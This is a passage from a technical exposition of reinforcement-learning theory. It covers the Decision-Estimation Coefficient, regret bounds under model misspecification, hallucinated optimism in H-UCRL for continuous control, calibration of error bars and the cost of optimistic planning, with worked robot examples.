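V⋆(M) is the best value in M, V(M, π) is the value of the learner's policy there, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the predictions of M and M̂ for an episode under π. D² is larger when an episode distinguishes the two models more easily, and it is 0 when their predictions are the same. The learner may lose reward only if it gains information, and γ sets how much it may lose for a given amount of information. The DEC of the class is the largest value of this expression over all estimates M̂.

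Foster and Rakhlin turn this game into an algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions. In each episode, the learner fits an estimate to its data, solves the game and draws a policy from the resulting distribution. Its regret is at most K times the DEC plus γ times the total estimation error. For a finite class, that error is of order log |𝒫|. For a class with Bellman rank d, the DEC is of order H²d/γ. Choosing γ to minimize the bound gives regret of order H√(dK · log |𝒫|) without optimism.

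The lower bound uses a version of the DEC that measures the largest regret in any model that the learner's data can hardly distinguish from the estimate. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) shows that this version determines both the upper and the lower bound. In the hidden-sequence example, let M̂ be a model in which every sequence fails. Whatever p the learner chooses, it enters some sequence with probability at most one in 1,048,576. In the model where that sequence is correct, the robot loses almost the full reward of 1 and almost never sees a result that contradicts M̂. Even with γ = 1,000, the DEC is above 0.99. No exploration rule can do better here, so optimism does not cause the difficulty.

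Optimism is the problem in another example with doors, which Foster and Rakhlin call the cheating code. Suppose 1,024 rooms give different rewards, all at least 0, and the robot wants the best room. Ten extra actions each have an average reward of 0 or −1, and these ten averages encode the number of the best room in binary. A learner that tries each of the ten often enough to average out the noise identifies the best room after losing on the order of 50 units of reward. An optimistic learner never takes these actions, because no model in its class makes them the best choice. It searches the rooms one by one, and its regret grows like √(1,024 · K), or about 32,000 after a million episodes. Posterior sampling has the same weakness, since the best policy for a sampled model never includes one of the ten actions.

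The regret bound for the optimistic learner still holds in this example, and the learner eventually finds the best room, but much more slowly than necessary. An optimistic learner discovers the errors in promising plans by trying them, but it wastes episodes when the most useful information comes from actions it already knows to be bad.

Optimism may also be useful within the newer method. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2022) adds a bonus that biases the estimate towards models with high values, and obtains regret bounds for bilinear classes. Foster and Rakhlin note that without this bonus, the DEC for the error measure that suits value functions has no polynomial bound. The regret with the bonus grows like K^(3/4).

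The upper and lower bounds still differ by the cost of estimation, about log |𝒫|, and the gap does not close in general. Recent work extends the framework in several directions:

- *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) connects the DEC to unlucky runs, giving a regret that every learner must risk with a chosen probability in some environment.
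- *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) develops a version for value-based learners facing an adversary.
- *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) replaces the information term with one for how well the learner's choices cover those of its competitors. This lets it use an ordinary regression on recorded data, but only for problems with a single decision per round.

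No known condition describes every class that a learner can handle in a reasonable number of episodes. Coverability, for example, requires a single distribution over states to cover the states that any policy visits. It holds in some environments with a high Bellman rank and fails in some with a low one.

### Large neural networks

None of these results provides a number for a modern network. This section's one exact result about neural networks is that even a single ReLU neuron with 100 inputs can have an eluder dimension of at least about 10⁴³, ignoring constants. Foster and Rakhlin show that a different algorithm does better on this class than the dimension suggests. A large eluder dimension therefore does not prove that learning with a network is impossible, but it does make the optimistic guarantee vacuous.

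The logarithm of the class size is also a problem. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent at most 2^(32,000,000) models, so log |𝒫| may be as large as 22 million. Even if d were 1, the bound of Wang and colleagues would exceed the trivial limit for more than the first 22 million episodes. That calculation counts every possible setting of the parameters, including the many that training would never produce, but the theory has no way to exclude them. Foster and Rakhlin acknowledge that the theory treats the network as a black box and ignores the effects of its architecture and training.

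They also note that provably efficient exploration is not yet robust in practical reinforcement learning, unlike in problems with one decision per round. One explanation they offer is that learning from scratch, with only a function class as prior knowledge, is too hard. A pre-trained model would supply much more prior knowledge, but nobody yet has a theory of how many episodes a learner needs when it starts from one.

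## What happens when no model in the class is correct?

If no model in the class matches the environment, an optimistic learner may keep losing some reward in every episode, so its regret bound includes a term proportional to K, the number of episodes. The loss per episode can be as large as the whole return, even if the best model in the class is off by only 1% at each step. In the worst case, the loss also grows with the number of features the learner uses. Widening the confidence set limits the loss but doesn't remove it, and most methods for doing so require the learner to know in advance how wrong its class is.

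### Where the optimism proof breaks

If the class does not include the true environment, every model in the confidence set may undervalue the best policy, and the optimism inequality Ṽₖ ≥ V⋆ can fail. The regret of an episode then has two parts, as it does for posterior sampling:

V⋆ − Vₖ = (V⋆ − Ṽₖ) + (Ṽₖ − Vₖ).

The learner's own data can reduce the second bracket until only the class's error is left, but the first bracket can stay positive however much data the learner collects, because the class contains no better model.

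To see how large the first bracket can be, suppose that the best model in the class is within ε of the true transition probabilities in L1 distance, at every state and action, and that it is still in the confidence set. The learner takes the highest value in the set, so Ṽₖ is at least the value that this model gives the best policy. By the simulation lemma, that value differs from V⋆ by a sum of H one-step errors. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the next state is worth at most H, so each one-step error is at most εH and the sum is at most

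ε · H².

With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, this is 100, the maximum possible return. A more careful calculation bounds the sum by εH(H − 1)/4, or about 25, because an L1 error of ε shifts only ε/2 of the probability and only H − h steps of reward remain after step h.

Losses of nearly this size can occur. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for patrolling a building and would earn nothing more after a breakdown. It never actually breaks down, but every model in its class has a breakdown probability of at least 0.005 per step, which is an L1 error of 0.01. Over 100 steps, the best model predicts a return of 78.8 instead of 100. If the robot can earn a known 79 by standing at the door, it does so in every episode and earns 21 less than it would by patrolling. The rewards it receives at the door match its predictions, as with the underrated corridor earlier. With episodes of 10 steps, the model would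 predict a return of 9.78 from patrolling instead of 10, an error of about 2%.

### A regret bound with a linear term

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a bound of this kind for environments that are almost linear MDPs. They assume that some linear function of the d features predicts every reward to within ζ and every next-state distribution to within ζ in total variation (half the L1 distance). Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, fits the values of actions directly by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Up to logarithms, its regret over K episodes is of order

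√(d³H⁴K) + ζdH²K.

With H = 100, d = 10 and ζ = 0.005, the second term is 500 per episode, five times the largest possible return. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is useful only if ζ is below 1/(dH), which is 0.001 here. Even then, the first term takes more than ten million episodes to fall below the trivial limit.

The proof keeps optimism approximately. Jin and colleagues show that the learner's values fall below the true optimal values by at most 4H²ζ, which takes the place of the exact inequality. To achieve this they widen the bonus in episode k to a multiple of

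(d + ζ√(kd)) · H / √m,

where m is roughly the number of times the learner has observed similar features. The ordinary numerator is constant, but the added part grows with √k because the model's errors may all point in the same direction, in which case averaging does not cancel them. If the learner's visits are spread evenly over the d feature directions, m is about k/d and the added part stays at ζdH forever. Over H steps this gives the ζdH² in the bound.

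These are worst-case figures, and typical errors may do less harm. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) includes a small simulation in which each action has a probability of up to ζ of sending the learner to an arbitrary fixed state. The paper describes the results as reasonably good even with considerable misspecification. The errors were random, though, and random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

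### Why more features can make the error worse

The factor d in the bound comes partly from the difficulty of the problem itself. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that a small error in a linear model can hide a reward about √d times as large as the error.

Suppose a building has a million corridors, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0. The robot has 11,053 features for each corridor. The feature vectors can all have length 1 while the inner product of any two lies between −0.1 and 0.1, because a space with that many dimensions has room for a million directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. The linear function whose weights are the features of the rewarded corridor predicts 1 for that corridor and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other, so the linear class contains a function that is wrong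 by at most ε = 0.1 anywhere. Even so, the robot needs about 500,000 trials on average to find the rewarded corridor.

If the rewards were exactly linear, the other corridors would give the small rewards that the function predicts, and the robot could combine them to work out the weights in at most 11,053 trials. The error of 0.1 is just large enough to cancel these small rewards, so each failed trial rules out one corridor and gives no information about the others. In general, with A actions, the construction hides a reward of ε√((d − 1)/(8 ln A)).

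A learner that accepts a loss of order ε√d can avoid this search. When rewards have no noise, Lattimore and colleagues prove that 4d ln ln d + 16 well-chosen trials are enough to find an action within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this takes 627 trials and gives a loss of at most about 0.30, however many actions there are. The trials must cover the feature space well enough that the fitted function never extrapolates far.

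The factor √d does not appear in supervised learning, where errors are averaged over test cases drawn from the training distribution. A planner instead selects its own test case, the action with the highest prediction.

### A tree with one rewarding leaf

With many steps, the same construction makes the number of episodes exponential in H. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, treat the hidden sequence from the previous section as a path through a binary tree to the only leaf with a reward of 1. They give the states feature vectors that are nearly at right angles, so a linear function approximates the action values of every policy to within δ. Any algorithm that finds a policy within ½ of the best with probability 0.9 still needs at least on the order of

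min{ 2^H, exp(dδ²/16) }

episodes. For H = 20 and δ = 0.1, about 22,200 features are enough to make this a million episodes. The bound holds even if the learner already knows all the transitions and can start from any state. Random feature vectors work too, so almost any choice of features produces a hard case of this kind.

This result is compatible with the positive ones. The amplified error δ√d is about 15 in the example, far more than the total reward of 1, so a guarantee that allows a loss of this order is vacuous.

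For a model-based learner, how model error is measured matters as much as its size. Du and colleagues prove the same lower bound for linear transition models that predict each individual transition probability to within δ. This requirement is weak in the tree, where the last level has 524,288 leaves and errors of 0.1 on each could add up to about 52,000. Jin and colleagues' bound avoids this problem because it uses total variation, which limits the sum of the errors over all next states.

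### A set that shrinks around the wrong model

The calculations so far rely on the best model in the class staying in the confidence set. Data from the real environment can remove that model, or can leave it as the only one in the set even though the plan computed from it is poor.

Suppose the robot uses the three-model class from the previous section (the door is open on 75%, 50% or 25% of trips) and the same log-likelihood margin of 4.1, but the door is actually open on 60% of trips and the long corridor pays 0.55. The robot first plans with the 75% model and takes the short corridor. On average, each trip improves the log-likelihood of the 50% model by 0.034 relative to the 75% model, so the robot drops the 75% model after about 120 trips. It then values the short corridor at 0.5 and switches to the long one, which loses an average of 0.05 on every later trip because the short corridor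 is actually worth 0.6.

The robot kept the most accurate model, but the model it dropped would have led to the better plan. More data cannot help, because further trips through the short corridor would only add evidence for the 50% model.

A different rule can eliminate every model. Suppose the robot keeps only models within a Hoeffding interval of the observed frequency, with δ = 0.01. If the observed frequency is 60%, the interval excludes the 75% model after 118 trips and the 50% model after 265. An empty set shows that the class is wrong, but the robot would switch to the long corridor after 118 trips and never make the other 147. If the long corridor's reward were only 0.45, the robot would keep using the short corridor until the set was empty, but the short corridor would be the right choice anyway. So in this example, the set becomes empty only when the error does no harm.

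Lattimore and colleagues construct a worse case for LinUCB, a standard optimistic algorithm for problems with a single choice per round. In the first half of the run, the learner has only one option per round, with features that alternate between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The true weights are (½, −½), but model errors of size ε reverse the sign of each reward, so the learner estimates weights close to (−½, ½). In the second half it can choose between an option with features (2, 1), which pays ½, and one that pays 0. It predicts −½ for the first and takes the second for the rest of the run. An error of 0.01 on tiny inputs has become an error of 1 on a large one. With ε = 0.01, the bonus becomes too small to prevent this in runs longer than about 70 million rounds. The learner loses ½ in half of all rounds, or K/4 in total. (The paper gives K/2, which does not match its own numbers.)

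### Widening the set

Both failures become less severe if the learner adds the model's possible error to its uncertainty. In the door example, the 50% model is wrong by 0.1. If the robot knows that the error is at most 0.1, it allows for the door being open on up to 60% of trips and correctly keeps taking the short corridor. But if the door were open on only 40% of trips, the same allowance would make the robot keep valuing the short corridor at 0.6 and permanently lose 0.15 per trip.

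With a single corridor, the robot could avoid this by ignoring the class and counting trips. With a million corridors, it would have to count trips in each one, losing the generalization the class was supposed to provide. The near-orthogonal construction shows that every learner faces this choice.

In Lattimore and colleagues' version for changing options, the extra bonus depends on how much each past observation influences the current prediction. The linear term is then of order εK√d, up to logarithms, and the learner again must know ε.

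For models, Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, remark that a larger confidence threshold would extend their regret bound to misspecified classes, but leave the details to future work. A rough calculation shows the likely cost. Their threshold β limits the total squared difference between a candidate's predictions of the next state's value and those of the best fit. If the best model has an L1 error of ε, each prediction can be off by εH/2, so β has to grow to about KH · (εH/2)² to keep that model in the set. Their regret bound contains the term 4√(dβKH), where d is the eluder dimension, and this becomes

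2√d · εH² · K.

This is the εH² from the simulation lemma again, multiplied by √d.

Value-targeted regression has an advantage here because a model counts as misspecified only if it gets the average value of the next state wrong. Jin and colleagues similarly note that their proof needs linearity only for the average next-state value, under the value functions the algorithm might use, not for the full next-state distribution.

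Recent work extends such bounds beyond linear features. For problems with one decision per round, *Taming the Monster Every Context* caps its exploration parameter at √(D/B), where √B is the misspecification and D measures how hard it is to cover the good choices. The learner therefore never stops exploring, which adds regret of order √(DB) per round. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies learners penalized for departing from a reference policy and gives regret bounds with explicit misspecification terms for general function classes, including in episodic problems.

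### When nobody knows ε

An engineer rarely knows ε, because in these theorems it is usually the largest error over all states and actions, while tests on held-out data measure average error. A learner can't always find ε by starting with a small guess and raising it whenever rewards fall short of its predictions. The robot that wrongly chose the long corridor received the reward it predicted, so it would never raise its guess.

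If the available actions stay the same, the learner can do without ε by eliminating actions in phases. In each phase, Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm chooses a small set of trials that covers the remaining actions well, fits a linear function to the data from that phase alone, and discards the actions that look clearly worse. It then doubles the length of the phase. It may discard the best action, but it always keeps one that is worse by at most a multiple of ε√d. This can happen once per phase, so the regret is at most of order

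√(dK ln(AK)) + εK√d · ln K.

Knowing ε would remove only the last logarithm. When the options change from round to round, elimination is hard to use, and in 2019 Lattimore and colleagues knew of no algorithm that achieved a similar bound without knowing ε. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) lists several later papers that handle misspecification in linear bandits and in reinforcement learning with linear features.

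Jin and colleagues' proof treats the model's errors as if an adversary had added them to the data, with a limit on the size of each error but not on their pattern. It therefore also covers some corrupted data, such as readings from a faulty sensor that are always off by up to that limit. If the total corruption is at most C, the learner can do better. With one choice per episode, the same least-squares argument needs an extra bonus of only C/√m, which adds regret of order C√(dK) instead of a term proportional to K. For the robot that made ten trips while builders were blocking the corridor, C is at most 10. Misspecification is worse because it can affect every observation, so its total can grow with K.

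### Competing with the best plan in the class

A learner whose class contains no correct model could aim only to match the best of the policies that are optimal under some model in the class. Guarantees of this kind are called agnostic. They are routine in supervised learning, where a learner can nearly match the best rule in a class even if every rule makes mistakes.

If the list of models is short, the learner can take the best policy for each model, follow each of these policies in the real environment, and compare the rewards. In the door example, the robot would try both corridors and find that the short one gives a reward of 0.6. The regret relative to the best of N policies is of order H√(NK), up to logarithms, whatever the true dynamics are. But each policy needs its own trials, so with a million policies the bound is no better than the trivial limit until after a million episodes.

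In general, no algorithm can do much better. Du and colleagues prove that a learner may need on the order of min{2^H, 2^d} episodes to find a policy whose value is within ¼ of optimal, even if the best policy is exactly linear in the features and clearly separates good actions from bad ones. If the learner can observe an expert following the best policy, it needs only polynomially many episodes.

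## What does hallucinated optimism guarantee for continuous control?

H-UCRL is an optimistic algorithm for systems with continuous states and actions. Its average regret per episode tends to zero if its error bars contain the true dynamics everywhere and its model generalises well enough. But the regret bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the episode length H. Even with moderate constants and only 20 steps per episode, the bound stays above the trivial limit for about 20 trillion episodes. Other algorithms have much smaller bounds, but their theorems assume planning or sampling steps that are intractable in general.

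### Imaginary controls

A robot arm's state s might be 14 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and its action a might be 7 motor commands. The next state is f(s, a) plus noise, where f is unknown. After each episode, the learner fits a model that gives a predicted next state μ(s, a) for every state and action, along with a standard deviation σ(s, a) for each state variable. This σ measures only epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty about f, not the noise). The confidence set contains every function within β·σ of μ, so β sets the width of the error bars.

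Searching all these functions for the one with the best plan is intractable in general. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, instead write each function in the set as

f̃(s, a) = μ(s, a) + β · σ(s, a) · η(s, a),

where every component of η lies between −1 and 1. If η is 0, the next state is the predicted one, and if η is 1 or −1, it lies at the end of an error bar. The planner treats η as a second set of controls. It plans for an arm with 21 controls, 7 real and 14 imaginary, and the imaginary ones cost nothing but can move the arm only within the error bars. This turns the search over models into an ordinary planning problem with more actions, which standard planners can attack. The learner then executes only the 7 real commands. As data narrow the error bars, the imaginary controls lose their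 power.

The H in the algorithm's name stands for "hallucinated", because the planner imagines control that it does not have.

### One imagined trip

Suppose a robot has three steps to get up a ramp, and at each step it can drive or wait. It gets a reward of 1 if it is at least 2 metres up after the third step, and loses 0.1 for each step it drives. Driving moves it 0.7 metres, but the model predicts 0.6. At a height of x metres along the ramp, σ is 0.1·(1 + x), because the robot has less data further up. With β = 2, the planner drives at all three steps and sets η to 1 each time.

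| After step | Predicted with η = 0 | Imagined with η = 1 | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 m | 0.80 m | 0.70 m |
| 2 | 1.20 m | 1.76 m | 1.40 m |
| 3 | 1.80 m | 2.91 m | 2.10 m |

The imagined trip earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the robot drives, and the real trip earns 0.7 too. A greedy planner that averages over the uncertainty would estimate about a one in four chance of completing the climb (if the errors are independent and normally distributed). The expected reward of about 0.25 is less than the 0.3 penalty for the climb, so the robot would wait at the bottom and learn nothing.

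The proof requires only that some choice of η reproduces the real dynamics, and here the values 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21 do so. The real trip is therefore among the planner's options, so the optimism inequality holds even if the imagined trip does not resemble the real one.

Each error bar starts from the previous imagined position, so the model's error bars need to be correct only for single steps, not for whole trips. But this means that after the first step, the real position may lie outside the error bar around the imagined one.

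### What the theorem assumes

Curi and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function and that every episode starts from the same known state, though standard techniques can relax both conditions. They also assume that the noise is independent across steps and sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer.

The dynamics, the model's μ and σ, the reward and every policy must also be Lipschitz continuous. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Many networks and reward functions are Lipschitz, but the reward on the ramp is not, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at 2 metres. Collisions are also a problem, since a tiny change in a robot's position can decide whether it hits a door frame.

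The strongest assumption is calibration. With probability at least 1 − δ, every variable of the true next state (before noise) must lie within β·σ of its prediction, simultaneously for all states and actions and after every episode.

### The regret bound

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of H-UCRL after K episodes is at most of order

(β · L_σ)^H · √(K · H³ · I_K),

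where L_σ is the Lipschitz constant of σ and β is its value at the end of the run. The complexity term I_K adds up the squared uncertainty that the model has at each state and action just before the episode that visits it, for the worst K episodes that anyone could choose. It takes over the role of the pigeonhole sum. If each visit also teaches the model about similar states, later visits add little, and I_K grows more slowly than K. If the model never learns, I_K grows in proportion to K, and so does the bound.

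For most models, including neural networks, nobody can compute I_K or prove that it grows slowly. Gaussian processes are an exception. A Gaussian process predicts a function's value at a new input from its values at other inputs, using a kernel that specifies how strongly the values at any two inputs are related. The uncertainty of the prediction depends on which inputs the learner has tried, not on the values it observed.

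The information that n observations reveal about the function is

½ ln(1 + σ₀²(x₁)/v) + … + ½ ln(1 + σₙ₋₁²(xₙ)/v),

where v is the variance of the noise and σᵢ₋₁(xᵢ) is the uncertainty at the i-th input just before observing it. Suppose the uncertainty starts at 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The first observation then reveals 2.3 units. Repeating it at the same input raises the total only to 4.6 after 100 observations and 6.9 after 10,000. If the inputs were unrelated, 100 observations would reveal 231.

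The term γ is the largest total information gain possible from the given number of observations. For the common squared-exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, γ grows only as a power of the logarithm of that number when the states and actions are bounded. Curi and colleagues show that I_K is at most a constant multiple of H·p·γ, where p is the number of state variables. The factor H appears because the model learns only between episodes, so the same uncertainty may recur H times within one episode.

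Gaussian processes also have a proof of calibration. If the function has a norm of at most B, a suitable width is

β = B + 4 · (noise) · √(I + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where I is the information that the data have revealed so far. The norm measures how complicated the function is from the point of view of the kernel. The guarantee covers every function with norm at most B, even one that an opponent has picked, but the learner has to know B in advance.

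### A factor that multiplies at every step

If β·L_σ = 2, the factor (β·L_σ)^H is about a million for H = 20 and 10¹⁵ for H = 50. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the bound would exceed the trivial limit HK for the first 2 × 10¹³ episodes at H = 20 and the first 6 × 10³¹ at H = 50, even if I_K and the unstated constant were only 1.

The factor comes from comparing the imagined trip with the real one. Let eₙ be the distance between them after n steps. For a policy that does not react to the state, the proof shows that

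eₙ₊₁ ≤ 2β · σ(sₙ) + (L_f + 2β · L_σ) · eₙ,

where sₙ is the real state and L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The first term is the new error at this step. The second multiplies the old distance, partly because the real system may amplify differences, and partly because the imagined robot has reached a place where its error bars may be wider.

This can happen in an imagined trajectory. If the ramp went on forever, the imagined trajectory with η = 1 would put the robot 149 metres up after 20 steps, when it was really at 14 metres, and 36 kilometres up after 50 steps, when it was really at 35 metres. The actual loss cannot be that large, since an episode can lose at most its whole reward, but the proof does not use this limit.

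The short formula also understates the factor in the proof, which for such a policy is (1 + L_f + 2β·L_σ)^(H−1). With L_f = 1 and β·L_σ = 2, the factor is 6 × 10¹⁴ at H = 20.

β also grows as the learner collects data. With B = 1, noise of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is 2.5 when the data provide 10 units of information and 5.1 when they provide 100. This increase multiplies β²⁰ by about 1.5 million. L_σ does not grow with the data. Curi and colleagues had to prove this separately, because earlier limits on L_σ did grow with the data and would have made the regret bound useless.

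The resulting bound for squared-exponential kernels contains (log K)^((H+1)/2). This term grows more slowly than any positive power of K, so the regret is sublinear for every fixed H. But at H = 20, (ln K)^10.5 exceeds √K until K reaches about 4 × 10⁴¹.

For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, γ grows like a power of K. If γ grew like K^0.1, the bound would be sublinear only for episodes of 8 steps or fewer. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not sublinear for long episodes with these kernels.

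### Ways to avoid the factor

The planner in H-UCRL may send two neighbouring imagined states in opposite directions, which the real system would not do. A learner that knows L_f can rule this out by considering only L_f-Lipschitz functions. Curi and colleagues prove that L_f^H then replaces (β·L_σ)^H. (Their main text gives a smaller factor, (L_f·β)^½, which does not match the theorem in their appendix.) At H = 50, L_f^H is 1 for L_f = 1 and 117 for L_f = 1.1, but still 10¹⁵ for L_f = 2. Engineers rarely know L_f, and the restricted search is intractable when the system is noisy. Curi and colleagues therefore describe the exponential factor as a trade-off for a practical algorithm.

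Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019) make a related assumption, that the value function has a known Lipschitz constant L. An error that moves the next state by a distance e then changes the value by at most L·e, however long the rest of the episode is. Curi and colleagues object that this assumption hides the difficulty, because without further assumptions L grows at least linearly with the episode length H and may be much larger.

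Gaussian noise can also stop model errors from compounding. Suppose the noise in a robot's position has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the model's prediction of the next position is off by 0.01 metres. The predicted and real distributions of that position overlap by 96%, so the error can change the expected reward by at most 4% of the maximum reward available in the rest of the episode. By the simulation lemma, these losses add up over the steps instead of multiplying. The argument works for any value function, but it fails if the noise is tiny, because the two distributions then hardly overlap, as they would here with a standard deviation of 0.001 metres.

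*Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) compares the known bounds for systems with Gaussian noise. The table shows four of them, converted and evaluated at H = 20, a million episodes and γ = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. The trivial regret bound is 20 million.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Kind of regret | In the example |
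|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), optimistic | L · γ · √(HK) | Frequentist | 890,000 if L = 20 |
| Kakade and colleagues (2020), optimistic | γ · √(H³K) | Frequentist | 890,000 |
| H-UCRL (2020) | H² · γ^((H+1)/2) · √K | Frequentist | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| GP-PSRL (2026) | √(H³ · γ · K) | Bayesian | 280,000 |

Kakade and colleagues assume that some procedure solves the optimistic planning problem exactly, but Curi and colleagues note that Kakade's experiments use posterior sampling instead.

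GP-PSRL is posterior sampling with a Gaussian process prior over the dynamics. Flynn and colleagues prove the bound in the table assuming only that the kernel is bounded and Hölder continuous, a weak form of smoothness. An earlier bound for Gaussian process priors, also by Chowdhury and Gopalan, required a four-times differentiable kernel and had a factor exponential in the information gain of a single episode.

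The new proof also handles unbounded states, which are unavoidable with Gaussian noise. On an unbounded space, observations can be so far apart that they are unrelated, and the information gain then grows linearly with their number. Flynn and colleagues show that, with high probability, the learner stays within a distance of the origin that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

Their bound assumes exact draws from the posterior and an optimal policy for each draw. Curi and colleagues consider exact draws intractable for Gaussian processes on continuous states.

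### Kernel results of 2026

Other work assumes that the kernel describes the transition probabilities themselves, not the average next state. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study kernels of Matérn type with smoothness ν and assume that the density of each possible next state, as a function of the current state and action, has a bounded norm. With d_S state variables and d_A action variables, the best possible regret grows, up to logarithms, like K to the power of the larger of

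(ν + d_A)/(2ν + d_A) and (ν + d_A + 3d_S/2)/(2ν + d_A + 2d_S).

For ν = 2.5, three state variables and one action variable, the exponent is 0.67, which gives a regret of about 10,000 after a million episodes, ignoring constants. If the learner could choose all four numbers, as in a problem with one decision per episode, the exponent would be 0.72 and the regret about 21,500. The exponent is smaller for control because the learner chooses only the action, and the environment spreads the next states so widely that no small region can matter too much. The best earlier bound that covers all smoothness levels has an exponent of 0.81 in this case.

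Hu and Simchi-Levi match this rate with an algorithm whose regret depends only polynomially on H. Their result does not improve the bound for H-UCRL, because the assumptions differ. They also repeat a warning that a regret proof by Vakili and Olkhovskaya (2023) has a gap, because the proof controls the estimated values of next states only within a small region, and the next states may lie outside it.

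A learner that averages over past transitions from similar states and actions doesn't need a norm bound. Long, Li and Wu (2026), in *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels*, prove a bound for this method that grows like K^0.875 with three state variables and one action variable, much faster than Hu and Simchi-Levi's. They avoid an exponential factor by assuming that the system contracts, meaning that the same action brings two nearby states closer together on average. If the distance shrinks by at least 10% per step, the value function's Lipschitz constant is at most 10 times that of the reward, however long the episode. A pendulum balanced upright violates this assumption, because small differences in its angle grow.

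### Calibration everywhere and calibration on average

Neural networks are not calibrated in general, and Curi and colleagues suggest recalibrating them. A common method is to set aside some recorded transitions and widen or narrow the error bars until, for example, 95% of the recorded outcomes fall within the 95% bars. This makes the error bars right on average over the recorded transitions, but the theorem requires them all to be right at once.

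Suppose 950 of 1,000 recorded transitions come from flat corridors and 50 from ramps. If the model's error bars contain every corridor outcome and no ramp outcome, it passes the test with exactly 95% coverage, even though its predictions for ramps may be badly wrong.

Widening all the error bars until they cover the model's errors on the ramps makes β²⁰ much larger. If the model is off by 0.3 metres on a ramp where σ is 0.01, β has to be 30. β²⁰ is then about 3 × 10²³ times larger than it would be if β = 2 were enough.

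The regret proof uses calibration in two places. The error bars must be correct where the best policy goes, so that the optimism inequality holds, and along the imagined trip, to limit how far the real trip can fall short of it. The recorded transitions come from earlier policies and may cover neither place. As with the overrated and underrated corridors, the robot's own trips can correct errors along the imagined trip but may never correct errors where the best policy goes.

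The planner's search makes average calibration even less useful, because it favours trips that the model overrates, as in the building with ten corridors.

For a Gaussian process, calibration everywhere follows from the assumptions about the kernel and B, not from a test. If the true dynamics are more complicated than B allows, the error bars may be too narrow where the learner has no data to detect the problem. There is no comparable theorem for a recalibrated network, so H-UCRL's guarantee does not automatically carry over to it. The algorithm may still work well in practice, as it did in the original paper's simulations with ensembles of networks.

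### Training against an adversary

A policy that is nearly optimal in training may fail when conditions change. In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) therefore add an adversary that also influences the next state. If a car is learning to brake, the adversary might choose the road surface. A policy's value is now its reward against the worst adversary, and regret compares this value with the best possible value.

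RH-UCRL uses imaginary controls to choose two policies. It first chooses the learner's policy that does best against the worst adversary, with imaginary controls that help the learner. It then chooses the adversary's policy that hurts this policy most, with imaginary controls that help the adversary. Both policies run on the real system during training, so a car learning to brake, for example, also has to brake on bad surfaces. At the end, the algorithm returns the policy with the highest pessimistic value among those it has tried.

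The adversary has to explore because it may otherwise settle on a harmless choice. In one simulation, a pendulum had to stay upright whatever its mass. An adversary that followed the model's average prediction soon chose a small mass and never changed it, and the resulting policy performed poorly with other masses. In another test, the researchers froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. On the pendulum, only RH-UCRL's policy withstood the new adversary.

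The regret bound has the same form as before, with a factor C^H·β^H, where C combines the Lipschitz constants as in the bound for RHC-UCRL. The theorem also gives the number of episodes after which the returned policy is within ε of the best robust policy. For H = 10, ε = 1 and all Lipschitz constants and other quantities equal to 1, the number is about 10²¹ episodes.

The paper also suggests that the figures for H-UCRL with squared-exponential kernels are too low. It raises the logarithm to the power (H + 1)/2 for linear kernels, but for squared-exponential kernels it multiplies this power by the number of state and action variables, including the adversary's. With five such variables and H = 20, the logarithmic factor exceeds √K until about 10²⁹⁸ episodes, instead of 4 × 10⁴¹.

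## How hard is it to plan over a set of models?

If a confidence set constrains each state-action pair separately, finding its most favourable policy and model takes little more work than ordinary planning. If constraints link different states, the same task can be NP-hard, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP. A learner can ignore the links and remain optimistic, but it then usually needs more data. If its planner instead fails to find the optimistic optimum, the error can add to the regret in every episode, and the regret theorem no longer covers the algorithm.

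### Three costs

An optimistic learner has to fit its confidence set, plan in any one known model, and choose the best pair of a policy and a model from the set. Fitting often takes little computation. UCRL2 only updates its counts. The ridge regression in SMRL, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, has 500 unknowns in the earlier example, and a laptop can solve it in a fraction of a second.

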